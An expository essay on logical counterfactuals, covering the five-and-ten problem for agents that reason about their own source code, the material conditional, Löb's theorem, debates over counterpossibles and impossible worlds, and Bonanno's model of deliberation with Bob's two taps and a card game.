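# Logical counterfactuals and the material conditional: what would happen if an agent did what it provably does not do

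## The question, and the logic needed to ask it

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if some mathematical or logical fact were different. Such claims arise when a computer program has to compare its own options. For example, suppose a program must return either "take $5" or "take $10", uses no random numbers or outside input, and returns "take $10". Calling this the better choice means claiming that the program's owner would have five dollars less if it had returned "take $5".

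That comparison has an odd premise. The program's answer follows from its text, much as the product of 7 and 8 follows from the rules of multiplication. Run it tomorrow, or on another machine, and it returns "take $10" again. So "this program returns 'take $5'" is false in the way that "7 × 8 = 54" is false, and anyone who asks what would have happened in that case is asking for the consequences of a mathematical falsehood. (A faulty chip could make a machine print "take $5", but then the machine would have failed to run the program. One could also write a new program that returns "take $5", but the question was about this one.)

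If a coin landed heads, "what if it had landed tails?" also supposes something false, but one can fully describe a world in which it landed tails without contradiction. In that world the thumb flicks a little harder and arithmetic stays the same. But a full description of a world in which the $10 program returns "take $5" has to contain an error in calculation.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, describes the puzzle using a decision function f and a problem x. Suppose that b is the best action and that f, a good decision function, returns it, so f(x) = b. To find out that b is best, the agent had to ask what would happen if f(x) = c, where c is another action. Until the calculation is over, f(x) = c may look possible to the agent, but it is impossible. Topper adds that the timing of the question makes no difference, since "what will happen if I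 choose c?" and "what would have happened if I had chosen c?" both mean "what if f(x) = c?". Randomness doesn't help either, because an agent that decides to flip a coin reaches that decision deterministically.

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) trace the difficulty to the agent being part of the world it reasons about. Someone playing a video game can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and ask what each press would do. An agent inside the world has no such function, only a single world in which it takes a single action. Demski and Garrabrant point out that probability theory offers no easy solution. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is usually calculated as P(B and A) divided by P(A), which is 0/0 if the agent is certain that it will not do A.

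### The material conditional

The cheapest way to give "if I take $5, I get u" a definite truth value is to borrow the "if" of elementary logic. Logicians write it A → B and call it the material conditional. It is false only when A is true and B is false:

| A | B | A → B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The material conditional A → B means "either not A, or B". The economist Bonanno (2020) interprets a deliberating person's conditionals this way in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*. "If I take action a, the outcome will be x" becomes "either I don't take action a or the outcome will be x". Part of the appeal is that this reading needs only propositional logic.

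The material conditional causes trouble in the two rows where A is false, because it is true in both. Let A be "the program returns 'take $5'". Since the program returns "take $10", A is false, and so "if the program returns 'take $5', its owner gets $5" is true. But "if the program returns 'take $5', its owner gets nothing" is also true, and so is "if the program returns 'take $5', its owner gets a million dollars". These conditionals do not contradict one another, because none of them implies that the program does return "take $5". Logicians call a conditional vacuously true when it is true only because its antecedent (the part after "if") is false or impossible. Vacuous truths don't help someone work out what the $5 option is worth, because there is one for every possible value.

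### Indicatives and subjunctives

Ordinary English has at least two other uses of "if", and the material conditional matches neither of them comfortably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difference with a pair of sentences from the philosopher Ernest Adams:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

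The sentence with "did" is an indicative conditional. It is about what actually happened, and it is true because somebody killed Kennedy. The sentence with "would have" is a subjunctive conditional, or counterfactual, and it is presumably false if Oswald acted alone.

Oswald did kill Kennedy, so the antecedent is false, and if both sentences are read as material conditionals, they are true whatever their consequents. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, nobody did" is then true, although nobody who knows how Kennedy died would accept it. Some philosophers still hold that the indicative is a material conditional, but this is disputed. Bonanno reports that a referee of his paper thought it by far the hardest view of natural-language conditionals to maintain. The material reading looks hopeless for the subjunctive, because people mostly use subjunctives when they take the antecedent to be false,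 and every subjunctive with a false antecedent would be true.

One repair is to demand more than the truth of A → B in the actual world. A strict conditional is true when A → B holds in every possible world that counts as relevant. That is too demanding, on the face of it. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true, while "if I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false. If every relevant world with a struck match were a world with a lit match, the worlds without oxygen would have to be among them, and the match would light there too. (Defenders of the strict conditional reply that the mention of oxygen changes which worlds are relevant.)

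Around 1970, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis proposed what became the most popular account among philosophers. They ordered possible worlds by how close they are to the actual one, and Lewis measured closeness by similarity. On this account, "If A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in all the closest worlds in which A holds. The closest worlds in which I strike the match have oxygen, so the match lights. Worlds without oxygen are further away and matter only when the antecedent requires them. Likewise, if I bet on heads, my bet still stands in the closest worlds in which the coin lands tails, so it is true that I would have lost.

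The account also has a clause for antecedents that hold in no accessible world at all: the counterfactual is then true. If the truths of mathematics are the same in every possible world, no world contains a run of the $10 program that returns "take $5", and every subjunctive about that case is true. This is vacuous truth again, reached by a longer route. (Philosophers call such conditionals counterpossibles, and they dispute whether all of them are true.)

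### Why choice seemed to need the subjunctive

Decision theorists adopted the subjunctive conditional because they wanted a conditional that expresses what an action brings about. Suppose a man always follows the weather forecast, and the forecast is always right. He can truly say "if I am carrying an umbrella tomorrow, it will be raining". But to decide whether to carry it, he needs to know what the weather would be if he were to leave it at home. The weather would be the same, so it makes no sense to leave the umbrella at home to keep the weather dry.

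Allan Gibbard and William Harper made this the starting point of their theory in 1978. In the passage that Bonanno quotes, they hold that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, "what would happen if he performed that act", and they call the answers counterfactuals. The game theorist Robert Aumann similarly argued that choosing among alternatives means considering what would happen if one did something other than what one actually does. Causal decision theory, in one prominent form, says that one should take the action that would be most likely to lead to good outcomes if one took it. By contrast, the philosopher Keith DeRose holds that the conditionals used in deliberation are indicatives, and Bonanno agrees with him.

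### The agent and the universe as programs

To make the problem exact, researchers replace the person and the world with two programs. The agent program A() takes no input and returns an action. The universe program U() contains A() as a subprogram and returns a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a forum post on updateless decision theory (roughly, the proposal to choose as if one had not yet observed anything), the agent has the source code of both programs. A program can be written to contain a description of itself, a technique programmers call quining.

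For the choice between five and ten dollars, Demski and Garrabrant give a universe program of two lines:

```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5,  return 5
```

It seems obvious from the program's text what would happen if A() returned 5. Suppose that A() returns 10, and that a second program differs only in its last line, which reads "if A() = 5, return 0". Both programs return 10, and the return instruction in that line never runs in either. The logical counterfactual is a question about that line, but the material conditional does not distinguish the two programs. Because A() = 5 is false, "A() = 5 → U() = 5" and "A() = 5 → U() = 0" are true of both.

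### Provability, consistency and soundness

An agent with the source code of U() cannot find its output by running it, because U() calls A(), which would run U() again, without end. The agent can instead try to prove things about the two programs, which requires a proof system. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes as the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. PA has a few axioms about zero, the step from a number to the next one, addition and multiplication. It also has the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a machine can check it.

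PA is only about numbers, but one can code programs and proofs as numbers, so "A() = 10" and "S is provable in PA" become statements of arithmetic. The lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explain that, for any relation a computer can decide, PA proves the instances that hold and refutes the ones that do not. So if A() returns 10, PA proves that A() = 10 and that A() ≠ 5. It then also proves every conditional with the false antecedent A() = 5, since these are all vacuously true, including both "A() = 5 → U() = 0" and "A() = 5 → U() = 1,000,000".

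A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency matters because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, which is called the principle of explosion. To see why, suppose a theory proves both P and not-P. From P it follows that P or Q, for any Q, and since not-P rules out P, Q follows. This is why we cannot investigate the $5 case by adding "A() = 5" to the axioms of PA and seeing what follows. PA already proves A() ≠ 5, so the enlarged theory is inconsistent and proves everything.

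Soundness is stronger than consistency. A theory of arithmetic is sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. A sound theory is consistent, since a statement and its negation are never both true, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) implies that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. PA can express the statement "no proof in PA ends with 0 = 1", which mathematicians generally believe, but PA does not prove it. Set theory, which is stronger, proves that PA is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency. The theorem also shows that a theory can be consistent but unsound. Suppose the axiom "PA is inconsistent" is added to PA. If this produced a contradiction, PA would refute the axiom and so prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out.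 The enlarged theory is therefore consistent if PA is, but its new axiom is false.

Martin Löb's 1955 theorem concerns statements of the form "if S is provable in PA, then S". All such statements are true because PA is sound, but Löb showed that PA proves one only when it also proves S. If □S means "S is provable in PA", the theorem can be written as □(□S → S) → □S.

Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin, who asked whether PA proves a sentence H that PA proves equivalent to "H is provable in PA". PA does prove H, by Löb's theorem, because half of the equivalence is "if H is provable, then H". The equivalence is therefore enough to prove H, though at first it seems compatible with either answer, since H would be true if PA proved it and false if PA didn't, with no contradiction in either case.

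Löb's theorem also implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* explains that "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 is provable, then 2 + 2 = 5", because 2 + 2 = 5 is false. So if PA proved that 2 + 2 = 5 is unprovable, it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5, by Löb's theorem.

This bears on choice because an agent that acts on proofs about its own action is in a position rather like that of Henkin's sentence. What it can prove affects its action, which in turn affects which statements about it are true. Patrick LaVictoire, whose introduction to the subject appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), says that the theorem illustrates the self-reference involved when "an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe".

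### Meaning and usefulness

It is unclear whether supposing that A() returns 5 means anything when A() in fact returns 10. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) asks which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would violate by returning something else, and what would then happen to other algorithms and other logical statements. In the match example, it was natural to keep the oxygen fixed and change the striking. It is much less clear what to hold fixed in arithmetic. If A() had returned 5, would an exact copy of A() on another machine also have returned 5? Would a program that differs from A() by one superfluous line? The paper leaves open whether such questions are meaningful and whether there is any satisfactory way to reason about them.

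Even if the material conditional fails to capture the English "would", it might still rank an agent's actions correctly, which is what the agent needs. Whether it does depends largely on what the agent knows when it chooses. Once the agent has a proof that A() ≠ 5, its conditionals about the $5 are useless. But it has to choose before then, when perhaps the only conditionals it can establish are the sensible ones that come from the text of U(). Bonanno defends the material conditional on the condition that the person deliberating still regards every available action as possible. This condition is hard to secure for an agent that searches for proofs about its own source code. By Löb's theorem, such an agent can find a valid proof that leads it to take the $5.

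## If Hobbes had squared the circle: conditionals with impossible antecedents

Philosophers argue about impossible antecedents mostly through examples that involve no programs at all. The best known concerns Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, who tried to square the circle: to construct, with straightedge and compass, a square with the same area as a given circle. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that π is transcendental, and it follows that nobody can do this. Now consider two sentences:

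- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the Andes would not have cared.
- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the Andes would have cared.

*Impossible Worlds* (Nolan 1997) introduced the "would not have cared" sentence, and later writers added its partner. Nearly everyone first thinks that the children would not have cared, because they had no way of knowing about a drawing in Hobbes's study and had worse things to worry about.

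The closest-worlds account, however, makes both sentences true, since no possible world contains a squared circle. Philosophers who accept this result, called vacuists, hold that all counterpossibles are true. Nonvacuists hold that some are false, and often cite the "would have cared" sentence as an example.

### The case for vacuism

Vacuists don't have to regard counterpossibles as pointless. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* discusses "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5". The theorem is a necessary truth, so for a vacuist this conditional is true. But Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof by writing the conditional down and deducing the theorem from it. A proof may only use steps that its author can justify, and nobody could justify this one without relying on the theorem.

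The quickest argument for vacuism starts from the seemingly harmless principle that if A could not hold without C, then if A held, C would hold. An impossible A cannot hold at all, so it cannot hold without C, whatever C is. By the principle, then, if A held, any C would hold.

David Lewis had a related argument about antecedents that contradict themselves. People make deductions inside a supposition, as in "If I had been in Paris, I would have been in France." The rule behind this is that if B logically implies C, and B would be so if A were so, then C would be so if A were so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* lists this rule among the minimal principles of the standard theory, along with the triviality that if A were so, A would be so. Now let A be a contradiction. By the principle of explosion, A logically implies every C. It follows from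 the triviality and the rule that every C would be so if A were so. To avoid this, one has to give up the rule, the triviality or classical logic.

A() = 5 does not contradict itself, so Lewis's argument doesn't apply to it directly. But the argument does apply once we assume that the axioms of PA would still hold if A() returned 5, because PA refutes A() = 5.

Williamson's argument from substitution uses the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", which both refer to the planet Venus. If a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it stayed on course, then it would have hit Phosphorus. Swapping the names makes no difference, since the conditional is about the rocket and the planet, not the planet's name. The counterfactual "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus" is true because its consequent repeats its antecedent. Replacing "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus" in the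 consequent gives "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus". Nonvacuists want to call this false, so they have to say that swapping names can turn a true counterfactual into a false one. Kocurek, who has studied this argument in detail, accepts that if some counterpossibles are true and others false, substitution fails for some of them.

Williamson objects to making counterfactuals sensitive to names. Belief is sensitive to names, since someone may believe that Hesperus is bright without believing that Phosphorus is, but counterfactuals are normally about the things themselves. If they become sensitive to names only when the antecedent is impossible, "if" works in two quite different ways, and speakers switch between them without noticing. If they are sensitive to names in ordinary cases too, there should be convincing examples, but Williamson knows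 of none.

Mathematicians also seem to assert counterpossibles whose consequents conflict. Let p! be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p. A version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime goes through two conditionals:

- If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime.
- If p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be composite.

Dividing p! + 1 by any number from 2 to p leaves a remainder of 1. So if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, because no smaller prime could divide it. But it would also be composite, because it is larger than p. The proof that there is no largest prime needs both conditionals. A nonvacuist who consults worlds where deduction fails has to explain why these steps are safe, when the purpose of such worlds was to stop impossible suppositions from leading to absurdities.

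### A mistake that everyone makes?

A vacuist still has to explain why "would have cared" sounds so false. Williamson proposes that people judge a conditional by supposing the antecedent, developing the scenario in imagination, and checking whether the consequent holds in it. Once they have accepted "if A, then C", they reject "if A, then not C" without further thought. This rule of thumb works well when A is possible. When A is impossible, both conditionals are true, so the rule leads people to reject a true one.

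One of Williamson's examples is "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would also be divisible by 3". It sounds false because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But an equally good argument supports it, though it takes longer to find. Since 288 is divisible by 3, if 289 were too, their difference, 1, would also be divisible by 3, and so would every whole number, including 290. On Williamson's view, people reach one conclusion first, either that 290 would be divisible by 3 or that it would not, and mistake it for the only true one.

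Williamson compares this to "every unicorn is hornless", which also sounds false until one learns to read "every" as logicians do and notices that there are no unicorns to serve as counterexamples. In *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, Berto, French, Priest and colleagues (2017) object that the comparison begs the question. They agree that a conditional is true if there are no circumstances in which its antecedent holds. The two sides disagree about whether there are any such circumstances, including impossible ones.

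They also test the rule of thumb on a contradictory antecedent. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" seems true, and so does "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining". With the same antecedent, "it would be Tuesday" and "it would not be Tuesday" both seem false. Someone who always rejected one conditional after accepting its opposite would not judge either pair this way. Williamson can accommodate the rain pair, and he uses it himself to show that the rule is fallible. The Tuesday pair is harder for him to explain. On his account, people reject one conditional because they have accepted the other, but here they accept neither.

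Berto and colleagues accept that people evaluate conditionals by supposing and imagining, but they think this method gets "would have cared" right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments that the psychologist Ruth Byrne published in 2024 as recent tests of such explanations. Experiments can show how people reach their verdicts. But because both sides already expect people to call the sentence false, the verdicts alone will not settle who is right.

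### Impossible worlds

Nolan's remedy keeps most of the closest-worlds account but adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. He evaluates a counterfactual at the closest worlds where its antecedent holds, whether or not those worlds are possible. Lewis could not accept this because he took other possible worlds to be as concrete as our own, and a concrete world containing a swan that is not a swan would make a contradiction literally true. Most philosophers think of worlds as something more like descriptions, and a set of sentences can describe an impossible situation without being impossible itself.

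Nolan holds that for every proposition that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. One of these is an "explosion" world, where every proposition is true, but Nolan regards it as very unlike ours. A world that differs from ours only in that Hobbes squares the circle in his study is much closer. The children in that world don't care, so it is false that they would have cared if Hobbes had squared the circle.

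Berto and colleagues describe a model with just two worlds, one possible and one impossible. A contradiction A is true in the impossible world, and an unrelated statement B is not. If we consult that world when supposing A, then "if A were so, B would be so" is false. An argument is valid in their system if it preserves truth at every possible world, where "and", "or" and "not" behave classically.

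Lewis's rule for deduction inside a supposition no longer holds. Berto and colleagues welcome this, because they don't think that if 2 were both equal and unequal to 3, it would be raining and not raining. They restore the rule for possible antecedents by assuming that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one, a condition Nolan had tentatively proposed. The rocket argument also still works under this condition. The rocket could have stayed on course, so only possible worlds matter, and Hesperus is Phosphorus in all of them.

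They hold that when the antecedent is impossible, swapping two names for the same thing can change whether a counterfactual is true. If the Morning Star were not the Evening Star, modern astronomy would be badly mistaken, but if the Morning Star were not the Morning Star, they say, modern logic would be. They deny that this makes counterfactuals a matter of how people think or speak, since an impossible world may just be one where the identity fails. This answers Williamson's charge that only talk about representations can be sensitive to which name is used. It does little to answer his complaint that "if" then behaves differently depending on whether the antecedent is possible, which a speaker may not know.

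They have two replies about the largest prime. The first is that "would" in such a proof means only that the consequent follows from the assumption. The second is that context determines which facts are held fixed. In a proof about primes, everyone holds the facts of addition and multiplication fixed, which makes both conditionals true. People hold less fixed when they discuss whether there might be a greatest number.

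Berto and colleagues also use their appeal to context to answer a puzzle about a wrong sum. Suppose someone who is asked for 5 + 7 says 11. If 5 + 7 were 13, that answer would surely still be wrong, since 11 is not 13. But Williamson argues that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1, so someone with no right answers would have one. Berto and colleagues reply that this argument holds fixed the facts about subtracting one from both sides, which would be among the first to fail if 5 + 7 were 13. Williamson thinks the appeal to context is too easy, since it can be used to reject any deductive argument, and listeners to the proof about primes don't notice any shift of context.

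### Which impossible world is closest?

For the Hobbes sentences, it is enough to say that the explosion world is far away. Other cases need a finer ordering, and nobody has a convincing general rule for it. Williamson quotes a proposal by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, who treat an impossible world as a set of sentences. On their rule, the closer of two such worlds is the one with fewer sentences inconsistent with the relevant background facts. If the worlds tie, the closer one preserves more of the implications that the speaker could recognise by reasoning alone. Williamson objects that counting is little use when both sets contain infinitely many inconsistent sentences of this kind. He also notes that the tie-breaker depends on what speakers can work out, which plays no part in Lewis's ordering of possible worlds.

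Berto and colleagues avoid counting by assigning each antecedent A its own relation between worlds, which relates our world to those where A holds and all else is equal. Context determines the relation. The account is flexible enough to fit almost any verdict about a counterpossible, so it predicts few of them.

Nolan admits that few general laws hold for these conditionals. Suppose the only two facts were that a red rose exists and that a red apple exists. Nolan denies that some flower would then have the same colour as some fruit, because that would be a third fact. In less extreme cases, he assumes that the impossibility would not affect unrelated matters. For example, if he had proved π rational and become rich as a result, he would have owned more than five dollars' worth of property, because the strange event in mathematics would not change ordinary facts about finance.

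### If the halting problem were decidable

Computability theory offers an example where mathematicians do have precise rules for reasoning from an impossible supposition. The philosopher Matthias Jenny has used it to argue that some counterpossibles in science are true and others false. The halting problem asks, for any program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program answers this correctly in every case, and so "if the halting problem were decidable" has an impossible antecedent. Compare:

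- If the halting problem were decidable, the validity problem would be decidable.
- If the halting problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable.

The validity problem is to decide whether a sentence of first-order logic is true under every interpretation. Every valid sentence has a proof, so a program can search for a proof of the sentence and stop if it finds one. Anyone who could tell whether that program stops could tell whether the sentence is valid. But being able to tell whether any program stops would not be enough to decide arithmetical truth, that is, whether an arbitrary sentence about the natural numbers is true. A specialist would therefore accept that if the halting problem were decidable, the validity problem would be too, but reject the corresponding conditional about arithmetical truth.

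The theory makes this exact with oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers every question of some fixed kind, such as whether an ordinary program halts. A problem is computable relative to an oracle if a program that can consult the oracle can solve it. The validity problem is computable relative to a halting oracle, but arithmetical truth is not, because the language of arithmetic can express every instance of the halting problem for programs that consult this oracle, and no such program can solve that problem.

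A vacuist can answer that the theorems are about relative computability and have no impossible antecedents, and that "if the halting problem were decidable" is just a loose way of introducing them. But nonvacuists can say the same about the largest prime, as Berto and colleagues do in one of their replies. Williamson warns against this move because anyone who dismisses the other side's mathematical examples as loose speech invites the same treatment, and his warning applies to vacuists here.

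Turing's proof also begins by supposing that a program H decides the halting problem. We can then build a program D that contains H, uses it to determine whether D will halt, and does the opposite. This is a contradiction, from which everything follows, including that arithmetical truth is decidable. The argument doesn't work for the oracle, because it has no program text to copy into D and answers questions only about ordinary programs, which do not consult it. The two suppositions are worded almost identically, but mathematicians can keep them apart because a definition fixes what each allows.

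### Supposing a change of language

One might conclude that "decidable" has changed its meaning, from "decidable by a program" to "decidable by a program with a halting oracle". Alexander Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak proposed in 2021 that all nonvacuous counterpossibles involve a shift of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view, the antecedent shifts the conventions for interpreting some of the words, and under the new conventions it expresses something possible. "If Pluto were a planet, there would be at least nine planets" has a natural reading like this. The speaker imagines that astronomers define "planet" differently, without having to imagine a bigger Pluto.

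The proposal also makes sense of disputes about logic. On hearing "If intuitionistic logic were correct", the listener interprets "not" and "or" as intuitionists do (they reject the law that every statement is either true or false) and then sees what follows. Unlike Nolan, Kocurek and Jerzak don't have to give up nearly every general law. Their conditional has a nontrivial logic even for contradictory antecedents, and Kocurek supplied axioms for it in 2024.

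This is harder to apply to Hobbes, who was presumably not trying to change the meaning of "square". Changing the convention can also seem to change the subject when someone asks what would have happened if a particular program had returned something else. If "A()" now stands for a program that returns 5, we can describe its consequences without contradiction, but they are the consequences of a different program.

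### If A() returned 5

If mathematical truths are necessary, as both sides usually assume, then for programs that take no input, vacuism gives the counterfactual "if A() returned a, U() would return u" the same truth value as the material conditional. When A() = a is false, it is impossible, so the counterfactual is vacuously true. When A() = a is true, it is true in every possible world, so the counterfactual is true exactly when U() = u is. A vacuist therefore gains nothing by switching from "does" to "would" in statements about the outputs of A() and U().

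In *The Metaphysics in Counterfactual Logic*, Elgin proves more generally that the counterfactual collapses into the material conditional exactly in a system called TRIV, where every truth is necessary. Facts about the output of a fixed program are necessary in this way, unlike ordinary facts about the weather. Elgin also shows that higher-order counterfactual logic, which allows generalisations about properties and propositions as well as objects, implies vacuism, so a nonvacuist has to reject some principle of that logic.

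Nonvacuists can say that "if A() returned 5, U() would return 5" is true and "if A() returned 5, U() would return a million" is false, which is the distinction the agent needs. But the agent's case is harder than Hobbes's. The children have nothing to do with geometry, so we can suppose that Hobbes squared the circle and leave the rest of the world unchanged. U() = 5 is itself a statement of arithmetic, and the agent needs the impossible output of A() to change the value of U(), and perhaps the outputs of exact copies of A(), but not the value of 7 × 8. In conversation, context may show what to hold fixed, but a designer who wants an agent to use impossible worlds has to specify how those worlds are ordered.

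The argument from substitution also causes trouble. A() is 10, so "A()" and "10" are two expressions for one number. If swapping them makes no difference, "what if A() were 5?" is the same question as "what if 10 were 5?", which can't give a sensible answer about money. A useful logical counterfactual therefore has to depend on whether the number is written as the numeral "10" or as the output of this program, although Williamson regards such dependence as a defect.

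All this takes the view of someone who knows what A() returns, but an agent that is still deliberating may not know that A() = 5 is impossible. Williamson insists that the truth of a counterfactual depends on whether its antecedent is possible, not on whether anyone knows it is false. But he also says that one can understand a counterpossible without knowing that it is one, and can even learn from it. For example, someone who wonders whether Plato was Socrates can infer that he was not after hearing from a trusted source that if they had been identical, 2 + 2 would have been 5. Similarly, an agent that proves "A() = 5 → 0 = 1" learns that it will not return 5.

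The philosopher Barbara Vetter holds that counterpossibles are nonvacuous only on an epistemic reading, which concerns what the evidence leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this reading with an FBI director who had narrowed the suspects in Kennedy's murder to Oswald and a man named Jones. When she later explains why she brought Jones in, she can truly say "if Oswald hadn't been the murderer, it would have been Jones", even though nobody would have shot Kennedy if Oswald had not.

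A conditional of this sort would state what the agent could infer about U() from A() = 5 while both answers were still open. The agent can infer "if A() returns 5, U() returns 5" from the text of U() without knowing which answer A() gives. To establish "if A() returns 5, U() returns a million", it would first have to find out that A() does not return 5. An agent that had not found this out could still compare its options sensibly using the plain material conditional, and Bonanno defends the material conditional for this situation.

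## Bob's two taps: the material conditional as a model of deliberation

In Bonanno's most fully worked example, Bob is abroad in Italy and wants a hot shower in his cold hotel bathroom. The left tap has no label and the right one has a "c", which stands for *caldo*, "hot". Bob takes it to mean "cold", so he expects hot water from the left tap.

Bonanno describes the situation with possible worlds. Each world specifies which tap the hot pipe runs to, which tap Bob turns, what comes out, and how much Bob likes it (1 for hot water, 0 for cold). Two ways of laying the pipes and two taps make four worlds:

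| World | Hot pipe runs to | Bob turns | Water | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | right tap | left tap | cold | 0 |
| β | left tap | left tap | hot | 1 |
| γ | left tap | right tap | cold | 0 |
| δ | right tap | right tap | hot | 1 |

The hot pipe runs to the right tap, so the actual world will be α or δ, depending on what Bob does. Bob thinks it runs to the left tap and hasn't decided which tap to turn, so he considers only β and γ possible.

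"Left → hot" is false only at α, where Bob turns the left tap and gets cold water. Its truth set, the set of worlds where it is true, is {β, γ, δ}. "Right → cold" is false only at δ, so its truth set is {α, β, γ}. Bob believes a statement if it is true at every world he considers possible. Those worlds are β and γ, which are in both truth sets, so he believes both conditionals. "Left → hot" is vacuously true at γ, where he turns the right tap, but this isn't a problem because he also considers β possible. He turns the left tap at β, so the conditional is true there only if the water is hot. "Left → cold" is false at β, so he doesn't believe it.

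Bonanno then calls a person rational at a world if he likes the outcome he believes his action leads to at least as much as the one he believes the alternative leads to. Bob is rational at α and β, where he turns the left tap, and irrational at γ and δ. Because his rationality depends on what he does and what he believes, he can be rational and get a cold shower, as at α, or irrational and get a hot one, as at δ.

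The table contains no world where the hot pipe runs to the left tap, Bob turns the left tap and the water is cold. Bonanno starts from a function that gives the outcome of every action in every environment (here, every way of laying the pipes), and he includes only worlds consistent with it. He can use a conditional as simple as the material conditional because this function already contains all the facts about what causes what. The function is much like the one from button presses to pictures that Demski and Garrabrant say an agent inside the world does not have.

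### If Bob knows which tap he will turn

The model assumes that, for every action available to Bob, he considers possible some world in which he takes it.

Suppose that Bob is certain he will turn the left tap. He then considers only β possible. Both "right → cold" and "right → hot" are true at β because Bob doesn't turn the right tap there, so he believes both. By Bonanno's definition he is rational whatever he does, because even if he turns the right tap after all, he believed that it would give hot water.

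The result is worse if Bob somehow becomes certain that he will turn the right tap. He then considers only γ possible and believes "right → cold". But he also vacuously believes "left → cold", so the left tap seems no better. Turning the right tap then counts as rational, although Bob still thinks that the hot pipe runs to the left one. The argument therefore depends on the assumption, because without it the same conditionals can justify the worse choice.

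Bonanno recognises that the material conditional fails once Bob knows what he will do, so he distinguishes stages. Before choosing, Bob says "if I turn the right tap, I will get cold water", which is a material conditional. Once he has decided and is reaching for the left tap, he says "if I were to turn the right tap, I would get cold water". Bonanno lets him say this if and only if he believed the material conditional before choosing. Later, under a hot shower, Bob says "if I had turned the right tap, I would have got cold water", which expresses the same earlier belief. Bonanno's account does not require a search for the closest world in which Bob turns the right tap.

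The proposal explains why Bob doesn't change his mind about the right tap merely because he has decided against it. If the left tap unexpectedly runs cold, he may well stop repeating his old belief. But the proposal requires an earlier stage at which both actions were open, and an agent that has always known what it will do has no sensible earlier conditionals to repeat.

### The card game

Considering both actions possible isn't enough. Suppose Bob considered only worlds β and δ possible. He might turn either tap, but he thinks he will turn whichever one is hot. He then believes both "left → hot" and "right → hot", as if his choice would determine which tap is hot. Bonanno excludes such beliefs with a second assumption, called independence. If Bob thinks he might take one action in a certain environment, he must also think he might take any other action in that environment.

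A card game shows what happens without independence. Bonanno adapts it from DeRose, who adapted it from a poker story by Gibbard. Pete and Gus each draw one card from a deck of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and each looks only at his own. Pete can quit and keep the $1,000 he has already won, or he can play. If he plays, the higher card wins, and Pete either doubles his money or loses all of it. Two observers write notes:

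- Zack has seen that Gus holds the 2, and he is sure that Pete won't play if he knows his card is lower. He writes "If Pete plays, he will win."
- Jack has seen both cards and knows that Pete holds the 1. He writes "If Pete plays, he will lose."

Neither observer has made a mistake. Gibbard thought that if such sentences are true or false at all, both of these must be true. Yet many philosophers hold that "if A, C" and "if A, not C" cannot both be true when A is possible. Gibbard concluded that indicative conditionals have no truth values.

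Bonanno instead drops the principle, as anyone who uses the material conditional must. In the worlds Zack considers possible, Pete either holds the 1 and quits or holds the 3, plays and wins, so "Pete plays → Pete wins" is true in both. In the worlds Jack considers possible, Pete either quits or plays the 1 and loses, so "Pete plays → Pete loses" is true in both. If Pete sensibly quits, both notes are true. If he foolishly plays, Zack's note is false, but Bonanno thinks Zack was still entitled to write it because he had good grounds for believing it.

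But Zack's note would be terrible advice for Pete. In the worlds Zack considers possible, Pete may play or quit, but he plays only when he holds the 3, which breaks independence. Pete knows that he holds the 1 and may do either, so he believes "I play → I lose" and does not believe "I play → I win".

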